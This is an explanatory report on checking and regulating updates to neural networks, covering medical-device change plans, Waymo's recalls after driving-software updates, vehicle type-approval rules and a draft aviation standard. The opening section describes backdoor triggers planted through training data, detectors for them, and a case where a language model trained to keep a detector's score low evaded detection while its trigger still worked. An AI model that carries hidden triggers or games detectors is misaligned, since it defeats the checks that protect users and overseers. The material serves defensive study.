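Attackers who can only corrupt training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels of training examples. For the attack to work, the training procedure must learn to tell triggered inputs from normal ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

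Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker and the defender both succeeded, and when it was hard, both did no better than chance. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an accident investigation, so the argument does not help an assessor who has none and wants to know whether a trigger exists.

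### What current detectors achieve

Practical detectors look for traces that known kinds of trigger tend to leave. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the largest programme of tests, TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis trains a classifier on statistics from clean and tampered networks, and trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the suspect network misbehave.

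The report gives one team's weight-analysis results for seven rounds of tests. It uses the same measure as Kabra and colleagues, on which guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in five rounds, which covered language processing, reinforcement learning and two sets of malware detectors. It scored 0.75 on networks that locate objects in images and 0.72 on a third set of malware detectors. Weight analysis worked less well on larger networks, where many small changes can add up to a trigger. Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion worked better as networks grew, but it takes much more computing.

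In a later contest, entrants had one minute to decide whether an image classifier contained a trigger. The best entry was right for 79% of networks and the second for 78%, according to *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), the runner-up's report. A medical assessor would need far better accuracy, although more time might have helped.

A detector that works very well on ordinary triggers can still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, looking for a token to which the suspect model's early layers have become unusually sensitive. In all 14 ordinary cases, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger phrase, and a version for detecting tampering flagged none of six clean models. When the attacker trained the model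 to keep the detector's score low, the method failed in all eight cases, and the trigger still worked every time.

An alarm can occur even when no one has tampered with the network. The TrojAI teams found that networks often develop weaknesses similar to planted ones when they learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A device maker would need to fix either kind of weakness.

Reese and colleagues say that the problem of removing a trigger without harming the rest of the network is still unsolved. Khilar found that the weights that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that make it work. Khilar restored all the weights that the detection method had examined to their original values, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. A maker who finds a trigger would therefore probably be safer training a new network on trusted data than trying to repair the old one.

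## Pre-approved changes to AI medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can get some future updates approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and the tests each one must pass. The maker can release an update without a new application if every change in it is listed and passes its tests.

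### When a change needs a new application

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

After a device receives 510(k) clearance, its maker has to apply again before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For devices with premarket approval, the maker has to apply before any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The maker initially judges whether a change requires an application, and records smaller changes in its own quality system.

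According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, this system evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Frequent retraining does not fit that expectation. Retraining can cause new errors even when the test score stays the same, so a maker can rarely rule out a significant effect. A maker that retrains every three months could need four applications a year. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged even as scanners and patients change.

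In December 2022, Congress passed a law under which a change to a device needs no new application if it follows a plan that the FDA has already approved or cleared. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the agency issued the current version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises that version for makers. The recommendations are not binding, and agency staff stressed in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, that plans are optional.

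### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every device will get the same update. A hospital might receive a version adapted to its own patients. For automatic updates, the agency suggests setting boundaries on what can change. A certified region of weights could in principle serve as such a boundary.

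The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will produce, test and release each change. It covers four subjects:

- Data: where new cases will come from, how experts will establish the correct answers, and how the maker will keep test cases away from the people and programs that train the network. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- Retraining: which parts of the network may change, and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain number of new cases or a drift in the data.
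- Performance tests: the measures, the statistical methods and the pass marks, all fixed in advance. The maker should compare the new version with both the original device and the latest version.
- Release: how the update will reach devices, what users will learn about it, how the maker will monitor results, and when it would go back to an earlier version.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. The manufacturer also assesses how the changes affect one another and the rest of the device, and what their combined effect is.

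If a new version fails its tests, the maker has to record the failure and keep the version off the market. The FDA allows a repeat test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. But repeated attempts make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing, and a maker independently tests ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

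### Which changes qualify

The FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable for a plan: improvements in measured performance, often through retraining; new sources of input, such as another model of scanner; and some changes in use, such as better support for a particular group of patients. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance uses six hypothetical devices to illustrate these limits.

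| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different standard for the correct answers |
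| Ultrasound assistant | Retraining to find more abnormalities with fewer false alarms | A new performance claim for some of the children it serves |
| Feeding-tube checker | Retraining, and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection with no unacceptable loss of accuracy | A new group of patients, or a different dose of the imaging drug |

A plan covers the method as well as the result. In the ventilator example, the maker had permission to retrain for those patients but could not follow the agreed protocol, so the permission no longer applied. Selling a device after departing from its plan is generally illegal, and changing the plan normally requires a new application.

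Users should be able to read in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The agency also suggests that makers consider whether users can decline an update, and whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and tell users if the results differ in a way that matters for care.

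### Retraining a patient monitor

The FDA's first example is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The maker wants to retrain it with more data to reduce false alarms. In the plan, the maker promises to show that false alarms fall significantly while sensitivity, the share of real episodes the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

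Suppose the original software detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of up to 3 percentage points. The maker collects data as the protocol requires, retrains the network, and runs both versions on 2,000 new episodes kept out of training. The original detects 1,800 and the new version 1,790. The new version misses 93 episodes that the original caught and catches 83 that the original missed. The difference in sensitivity is −0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.8 to +0.8. The lower end is within the 3-point margin, so the new version passes this test. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can update the labelling, inform users, record the change in its quality system and release the new weights.

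The FDA does not have to see these results first. The update meets the agreed limit, although it introduces 93 new errors. A plan that also limited newly missed episodes, or set separate limits for the most dangerous ones, would protect patients better.

In a second version of the example, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the maker notices that the network can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the maker must file a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

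### A lung-scan classifier updated under its plan

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan for later changes. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the update from version 1 to version 2 and compare the two versions. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

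The update went further than retraining. The maker kept the original network and added a second one, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, then combined the two outputs. If any of the extra inputs is missing, the device uses the original network alone.

The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected 44.6% of those 83, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points on either measure, and version 2 passed both tests.

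The paper does not list new errors, but they can be worked out from its totals. The versions gave different answers for 10 patients, and version 2 was right about 6 more patients overall, so it corrected 8 errors and introduced 2. The confidence intervals for the change in both measures extend below zero, which can happen only if there was at least one new error of each kind. Version 2 therefore missed one patient whom version 1 had identified and raised one new false alarm.

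This is a good result, but the test was not demanding. A 10-point margin would allow sensitivity to fall from 41% to just above 31%, losing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 detected. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the original patients is not a new independent validation. They also report a McNemar test with p = 1.00, but it compared the number of patients each version labelled as having the disease, which was 63 for both, rather than the versions' accuracy.

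### How many plans exist and what the public can see

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, although researchers disagree about the number. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023.

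*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 AI devices from 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review from April 2026, counts 34 among AI devices for radiology, 22 of them from 2025. The 28 plans from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. The counts may differ because the FDA's database and a device's public summary sometimes disagree. They disagreed for 9 of the review's 34 devices, and the researchers had to resolve those cases by hand. The review also counts 170 devices with plans across all device types, but many of these probably don't use AI, since the law covers every type of device.

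Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public documents disclosed. Eglovitch reports that 90% listed the planned changes, 83% gave a modification protocol, 74% explained how users would hear about updates and 72% included an impact assessment. Of the devices with a plan for informing users, 70% relied on labelling or instructions and 33% on messages in the software. The maker would write to users directly for only 30% of them, so a busy clinician could easily miss a change.

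A document can mention a protocol without giving enough detail to judge it. The radiology review scored public summaries on eight points taken from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None described continuous monitoring of performance, or how far the data would have to drift before the maker retrained the network. The plans themselves may contain these details, because makers can keep trade secrets out of public summaries, but outsiders cannot check whether the tests are strict enough.

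### What recalls reveal about updates

Recalls are a limited guide to how often updates harm patients, because counts of software recalls do not show how many followed a change of weights. The FDA publishes recalls and reports of malfunctions and injuries, and researchers have linked these records to AI devices. But a recall notice often gives only a broad cause, such as software design, which could mean a faulty display, an error in ordinary code or a badly retrained network. Unless the notice mentions the weights, readers cannot tell from it whether a change in them was responsible.

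The records probably also miss many of the errors that new weights cause. If a classifier overlooks a tumour, the doctor may not notice, and has no reason to suspect that last month's version would have found it. The FDA recognises part of this problem and suggests that makers explain how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not meet the definition of an adverse event.

Direct comparisons between versions are better evidence, but few exist for products on the market. The studies of Fibresolve and of the mammogram reader Transpara found no serious loss of overall performance after an update.

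### European rules on planned changes

The Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act both apply to AI medical devices in the European Union. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the maker defined at the original assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt.

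The exemption resembles a US plan, but the law gives less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not state how precisely a maker must define its planned changes. The term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in device law. Under device law, makers and notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, handle changes mainly through quality systems. The same retraining could count as a planned change under one law and need a new assessment under the other.

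*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* explains that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to keep their networks fixed. The reform, still a proposal as of November 2026, would add predetermined change control plans to device law, which would remove some of the mismatch.

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the date its high-risk rules would start applying to medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The date that applies to makers depends on the outcome of that proposal.

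### Generative models that change beneath a device

A predetermined change control plan depends on the device maker controlling the weights. The maker may not control them if the device is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company. If the device sends its queries to that company's servers, the company can replace the weights without changing any of the device maker's files, so a checksum of those files would not reveal the change.

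Generative AI devices accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to similar ones, so nobody can test every input. The FDA raised this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, and suggested assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. A device would first take standard benchmark tests, then have its performance confirmed in real or simulated clinical use (National Law Review, 2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale for how independently a device acts, from giving general information to acting on its own. The degree of scrutiny would depend partly on the device's place on this scale.

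The paper raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model as well as the device when the model comes from another company. It also proposes master files, through which a model's developer could give the FDA information about the model. This would address the problem, described by MedTech Dive, that neither the device maker nor the FDA may know how the underlying model works. A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each device maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

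A file that describes last month's model is of little use if the developer has since replaced it. The device maker could use a contract to require a fixed version and notice before the developer withdraws it, then test the replacement before switching. It could also send the model a stored set of cases every day and look for changes in the answers. Because a generative model's answers can vary even when its weights stay the same, the maker would have to repeat each case several times to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

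None of the FDA's proposals is a rule yet. The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to carry out the proposals. It lists 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), and the comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

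### Arguments for and against pre-approval

Supporters of pre-approval argue that delay also harms patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without pre-approved change plans, repeated applications could delay useful improvements. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that an improvement like theirs could previously take years to reach an authorised product. Plans may also improve testing, because a maker that sets its pass mark before retraining can't adjust it to suit the result.

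Critics can object that the maker judges its own update. The FDA reviews the method but normally doesn't see the results before the new version is used on patients. It doesn't intend to review the adequacy of changes made under the plan even when the maker later submits another application. Supporters can point out that the maker must keep the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted, and that departing from the plan is illegal. These requirements deter deliberate cheating better than they catch honest mistakes, which the FDA may discover only through an inspection or a complaint.

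Small losses could also build up over several updates. If each version's sensitivity only had to be within 3 points of the previous version's, five updates could reduce it by almost 15 points. Comparing every version with the original device, as the FDA recommends, prevents this. For 510(k) devices, the law also requires a maker that compares its device with an earlier one that has a plan to use the earlier device as it was before any changes under the plan.

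A harder objection to answer is that a maker has to choose its tests before it knows how a future version will fail. Monitoring and a way to restore the old version can limit the damage, but only if someone notices the failure. A maker could run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and have a doctor review every case where they disagree. This would take some extra work and catch many new errors, but it would miss cases that both versions get wrong.

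Some makers complain that plans allow too little. A plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, and according to the European reform paper, makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them. But a regulator can't judge the risks of a change that nobody has described, and a plan that allowed a wider range of changes would need broader tests to justify it. Makers can still submit an ordinary application for changes outside the plan.

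The secrecy of the plans is easier to fix. Makers can fairly protect their training methods, but publishing a pass mark or a limit on lost sensitivity would reveal little about how a network works. The radiology review recommends that the FDA require standard public reporting of monitoring and retraining triggers as a condition of authorising a plan. If makers also had to publish the number of new errors after each update, hospitals could consider those errors before installing it.

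## Software updates to automated vehicles

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States can change how the cars drive without first asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which mostly acts after a vehicle on the road turns out to have a defect. By contrast, the maker of a medical device must have the FDA authorize either a significant change or a plan for it. NHTSA publishes the companies' recall reports, which are some of the best public evidence of how updates to driving software go wrong.

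### One release for a whole fleet

An automated driving system typically uses trained neural networks to recognise objects in camera images and other sensor data, predict what other road users will do, and help plan the car's path. Ordinary code connects the networks and applies fixed rules. A new release can contain new weights, new code or both, and the cars download it wirelessly.

In a traditional recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who take their cars to a workshop to have a part replaced. This can take months, and some owners never come in. A wireless update can repair every car within days, but a faulty update can spread just as fast. A badly made part tends to fail in only some of the cars that have it, whereas a fault in the weights is present in every car that loads them.

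### A release that made cars pass school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, is out. In mid-September 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, widely deployed a software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

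Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a waiting Waymo car as an obstruction and moved it out of the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. A test of the predictions alone could have missed the error, since the new predictions may well have been more accurate on average. The aircraft networks had a similar problem when their scores passed through the rest of the collision-avoidance system.

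Waymo learned of the first known case, on 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. In October, while NHTSA was opening an investigation, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and found the cause. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before deciding to declare a recall on 2 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

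The report's only description of how Waymo checked the fix is the phrase "following successful validation", with no tests, pass marks or results. Waymo does not say whether the fault lay in trained weights or in other code. It left the form's cause field blank and mentioned only changes to the prediction method. Such predictors are usually trained networks, so the fix may have involved new weights, but new code would also fit the description.

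Incidents continued after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The timing is weak evidence that the fix failed completely. The cars drove with the fault for about two months and with the fix for almost a year, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if it had made them much rarer.

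At least one later incident also involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. New weights could not have corrected that answer, though a network that recognised the signals reliably would have made the query unnecessary.

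### Cars that drove into construction zones

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes another fault, which affected 3,871 vehicles. The cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April 2026 the company reviewed six events in Phoenix in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

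Waymo writes that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first would suggest a fault in perception and the second a fault in planning, but the company again left the cause field blank and did not say whether the fault was in the weights or the code. It did not link this fault to a particular release, so the cars may never have handled such zones properly.

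The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The report does not describe how the company checked the fix.

It evidently did not cover every case. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall over closed lanes, but it did not yet have a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

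A company can also leave the network unchanged and restrict where the cars drive. In April 2026 a Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mph road, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Such restrictions cannot introduce new errors into the network, but they work only if the company can predict where floods will occur.

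### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal authority approves a vehicle, or a later update, before it goes on the road. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and Waymo's reports list no breach of them. Manufacturers also have a separate duty to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and this duty covers driving software. States can add their own conditions, as California did.

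In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve each vehicle type before sale. That approval is based on tests of the vehicle at the time, so regulators needed a rule for later software changes. *UN Regulation No. 156*, from 2021, defines software as "digital data and instruction", so a change of weights alone should count as an update.

Under this regulation, the maker first has to show an authority that it manages updates properly, and receives a certificate that lasts up to three years. Then, for each update, it has to:

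- assess whether the update affects any approved system, and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle
- keep a record of the software versions, with checksums or similar data to detect changes
- confirm that the update has passed its verification and validation.

If an update affects approved characteristics, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. If the vehicle has a software identification number linked to the approval, that number must then change too. Amended rules on these numbers, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), became binding on 4 June 2026.

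For wireless updates, the car must also be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if the update fails or stops halfway. This requirement seems to be aimed at faulty installation, and it would not apply to an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive past stopped school buses.

The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes Regulation 156 as audit-based, meaning that its assessors examine the maker's procedures and interview the people involved. So the maker is the first to judge whether an update needs approval, which can be difficult. A maker that assessed a release like Waymo's by its purpose of changing predictions might see no reason to repeat the tests with school buses.

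### The UN rules of June 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The forum issued the same requirements under two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries accept each other's approvals. The other version falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

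The rules rely more on a safety case than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the maker's other main duties in the 1998 version: having a safety management system, testing the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitoring it in service.

A safety case can cover situations for which no standard test exists, and the maker can revise the parts that an update affects. But someone has to decide which evidence about the old weights still applies to the new ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change".

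Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, the maker sets safety requirements for a trained component, shows that the training and test data suit them, tests the component, and builds an argument that it is safe. The maker keeps reviewing that argument while the vehicles are in use. When the component changes, the maker has to repeat the steps that the change affects and check that the argument still holds. The specification does not set a number of test miles or a limit on new errors, so the maker has to justify its own.

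### Evidence for a new version

Makers can gather evidence about a new version in four main ways before all the cars have it.

Replay feeds recorded sensor data to the new version and compares its choices with those of the old one. It is safe and fast, and every version can be tested on the same scenes. But the recorded data does not change in response to the new version's choices. If the new version would have braked earlier, the rest of the recording does not reflect that, so replay is reliable only until the two versions diverge. Replay would still have been enough to reveal the school-bus fault if the recordings had included enough stopped buses and someone had checked what the new version did there.

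In simulation, other road users can respond to the car, and the maker can vary a rare scene thousands of times. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the simulated sensors and people match real ones.

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new software version runs in real cars while the old one still drives. The new version receives live data, and the car records where the two versions' decisions differ. This covers current traffic and roadworks that old recordings lack. However, because the new version doesn't control the car, the test doesn't show how it would handle the results of its own decisions. The car also needs enough computing power to run both versions.

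In a staged release, the new version drives a few cars first. This is the most realistic test, but a small first stage reveals only common faults. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. In the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November, that comes to about 18 million miles, with 12 known citations, or one per 1.5 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had tried the release for four weeks, it would have driven 400,000 miles. The chance of no citation in that distance is

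e^(−400,000/1,500,000) ≈ 77%.

Waymo's own monitoring can detect events that lead to no citation, so the real odds of noticing the fault were probably better than this. A rarer fault would still probably go unnoticed.

### Why road miles run out

Fatal crashes are much rarer than citations. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, close to the US average, and a maker wants to show with 95% confidence that a new version is no worse. By the rule of three, with miles in place of test cases, the new version would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Any fatal crash during the test would raise the mileage required.

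| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 474 million | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 630 million | 6.1 years |

Few versions stay in use that long. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks before its replacement began rolling out. In that time the fleet drove about 14 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance could rule out only fatal crash rates above about 21 per 100 million miles. Versions replaced this quickly will not accumulate enough miles if each has to start from zero.

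Makers therefore also count more common events. If human drivers have a certain kind of minor crash once per million miles, three million miles without one are enough to show with about 95% confidence that the automated cars have fewer. A fleet of this size drives that far in a week and a half. Waymo says that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But an update could make minor crashes rarer and still introduce a rare fatal error.

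The alternative is to carry over some of the evidence from earlier versions. A proof that two versions are equivalent would justify this, but current verifiers cannot handle a whole driving system. Replaying recorded drives through the new version can provide a weaker justification. Suppose a company has recordings of 300 million miles in which the old version drove well, and the new version would act differently once every 10,000 miles. That leaves 30,000 disagreements to examine. If none of the new actions would have led to a fatal crash, the update probably adds less than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. This takes as many miles as before, but the company can reuse the recordings for the next version instead of driving for another three years.

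This method also has weaknesses. For each disagreement, someone has to work out what would have happened next, usually by simulation. The company cannot count recordings it used to train the new version or to choose it from several candidates, and it may have stored only a small selection of its drives. The recordings also cover only the places where the old version drove. A company that expands from city streets to freeways has few relevant recordings, and its cars will encounter freeway construction zones that no recording contains.

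## The planned assurance standard for neural networks in aircraft

An aviation authority has to approve an aircraft's software before it enters service, whereas US car companies can release new driving software without prior approval and recall it later. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, both accept DO-178C as the way to show that ordinary software is safe enough. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a companion standard for neural networks, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in late 2026.

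### Levels and coverage in DO-178C

DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the harm a failure could do.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Both outcomes of every decision |
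| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | The standard sets no objectives |

The standard has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. They concern how developers work because no test could show directly that level A software is safe enough. For large airliners, authorities usually want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

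Developers write tests from the requirements, and a tool then records which parts of the code the tests have run, a measure called structural coverage. If some code has not run, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Engineers also have to test how the software handles invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and equipment failures, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

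The level A measure is called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose that spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft slow down, may rise only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the left or the right wheels are turning. Four tests are enough:

| On the ground | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Spoilers may rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
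| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that this condition affects the result. The first and third do the same for the left wheels, and the last two for the right wheels. If a programmer had written "left and right" instead of "left or right", the first test would fail.

### Why one test can cover a whole network

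The code that runs a neural network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU, and almost any input runs all of it. In the six-weight alarm, a reading of 3 makes unit A active and leaves unit B at zero, so that one reading covers both outcomes of the ReLU's only decision. A reading of 2 covers the other outcome of the final comparison with 0.5. These two tests give full coverage even by the level A measure. The faulty alarm with an outgoing weight of −1.1 passes both tests but stays silent at readings of 9 and 10.

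Measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code does not help. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. A stricter measure could require each neuron to be active in one test and at zero in another. Readings of 2 and 4 would satisfy that requirement, but the faulty alarm passes those tests too.

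Coverage is even less useful for judging an update. New weights don't change the code, so the old tests will usually produce the same coverage report even if the device's behaviour has changed a lot.

### What the new standard would add

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first issue would cover networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, up to level C. It would apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground-based air traffic systems. It would not cover information security or human factors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

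The draft treats one or more networks, together with the data processing they need, as a single unit called a machine learning constituent. This makes sense because a change in how software crops or brightens an image can alter the result as much as a change of weights can. The maker's work on the constituent has three main parts:

- Data: the maker sets quality requirements, collects and prepares the data, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
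- Training: the maker builds and trains the network, then verifies it against the constituent's requirements.
- Implementation: the maker turns the trained network into software or hardware under the existing standards, and shows that it still performs as it did after training.

The requirements set performance thresholds with an acceptable error rate. However, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the network that is installed in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties the FAA wants makers to measure, including the expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. The results on retrained medical classifiers support the FAA's position. Networks produced by the same process, differing only in their random seed, behaved differently on unfamiliar images, so an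 assessor who approved only the process would have approved all of them.

### A late standard and unfinished rules

The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. In its annual report that June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, gives a new target of 31 December 2026, with a supporting document on use cases to follow by mid-2027. A second issue of the standard would cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

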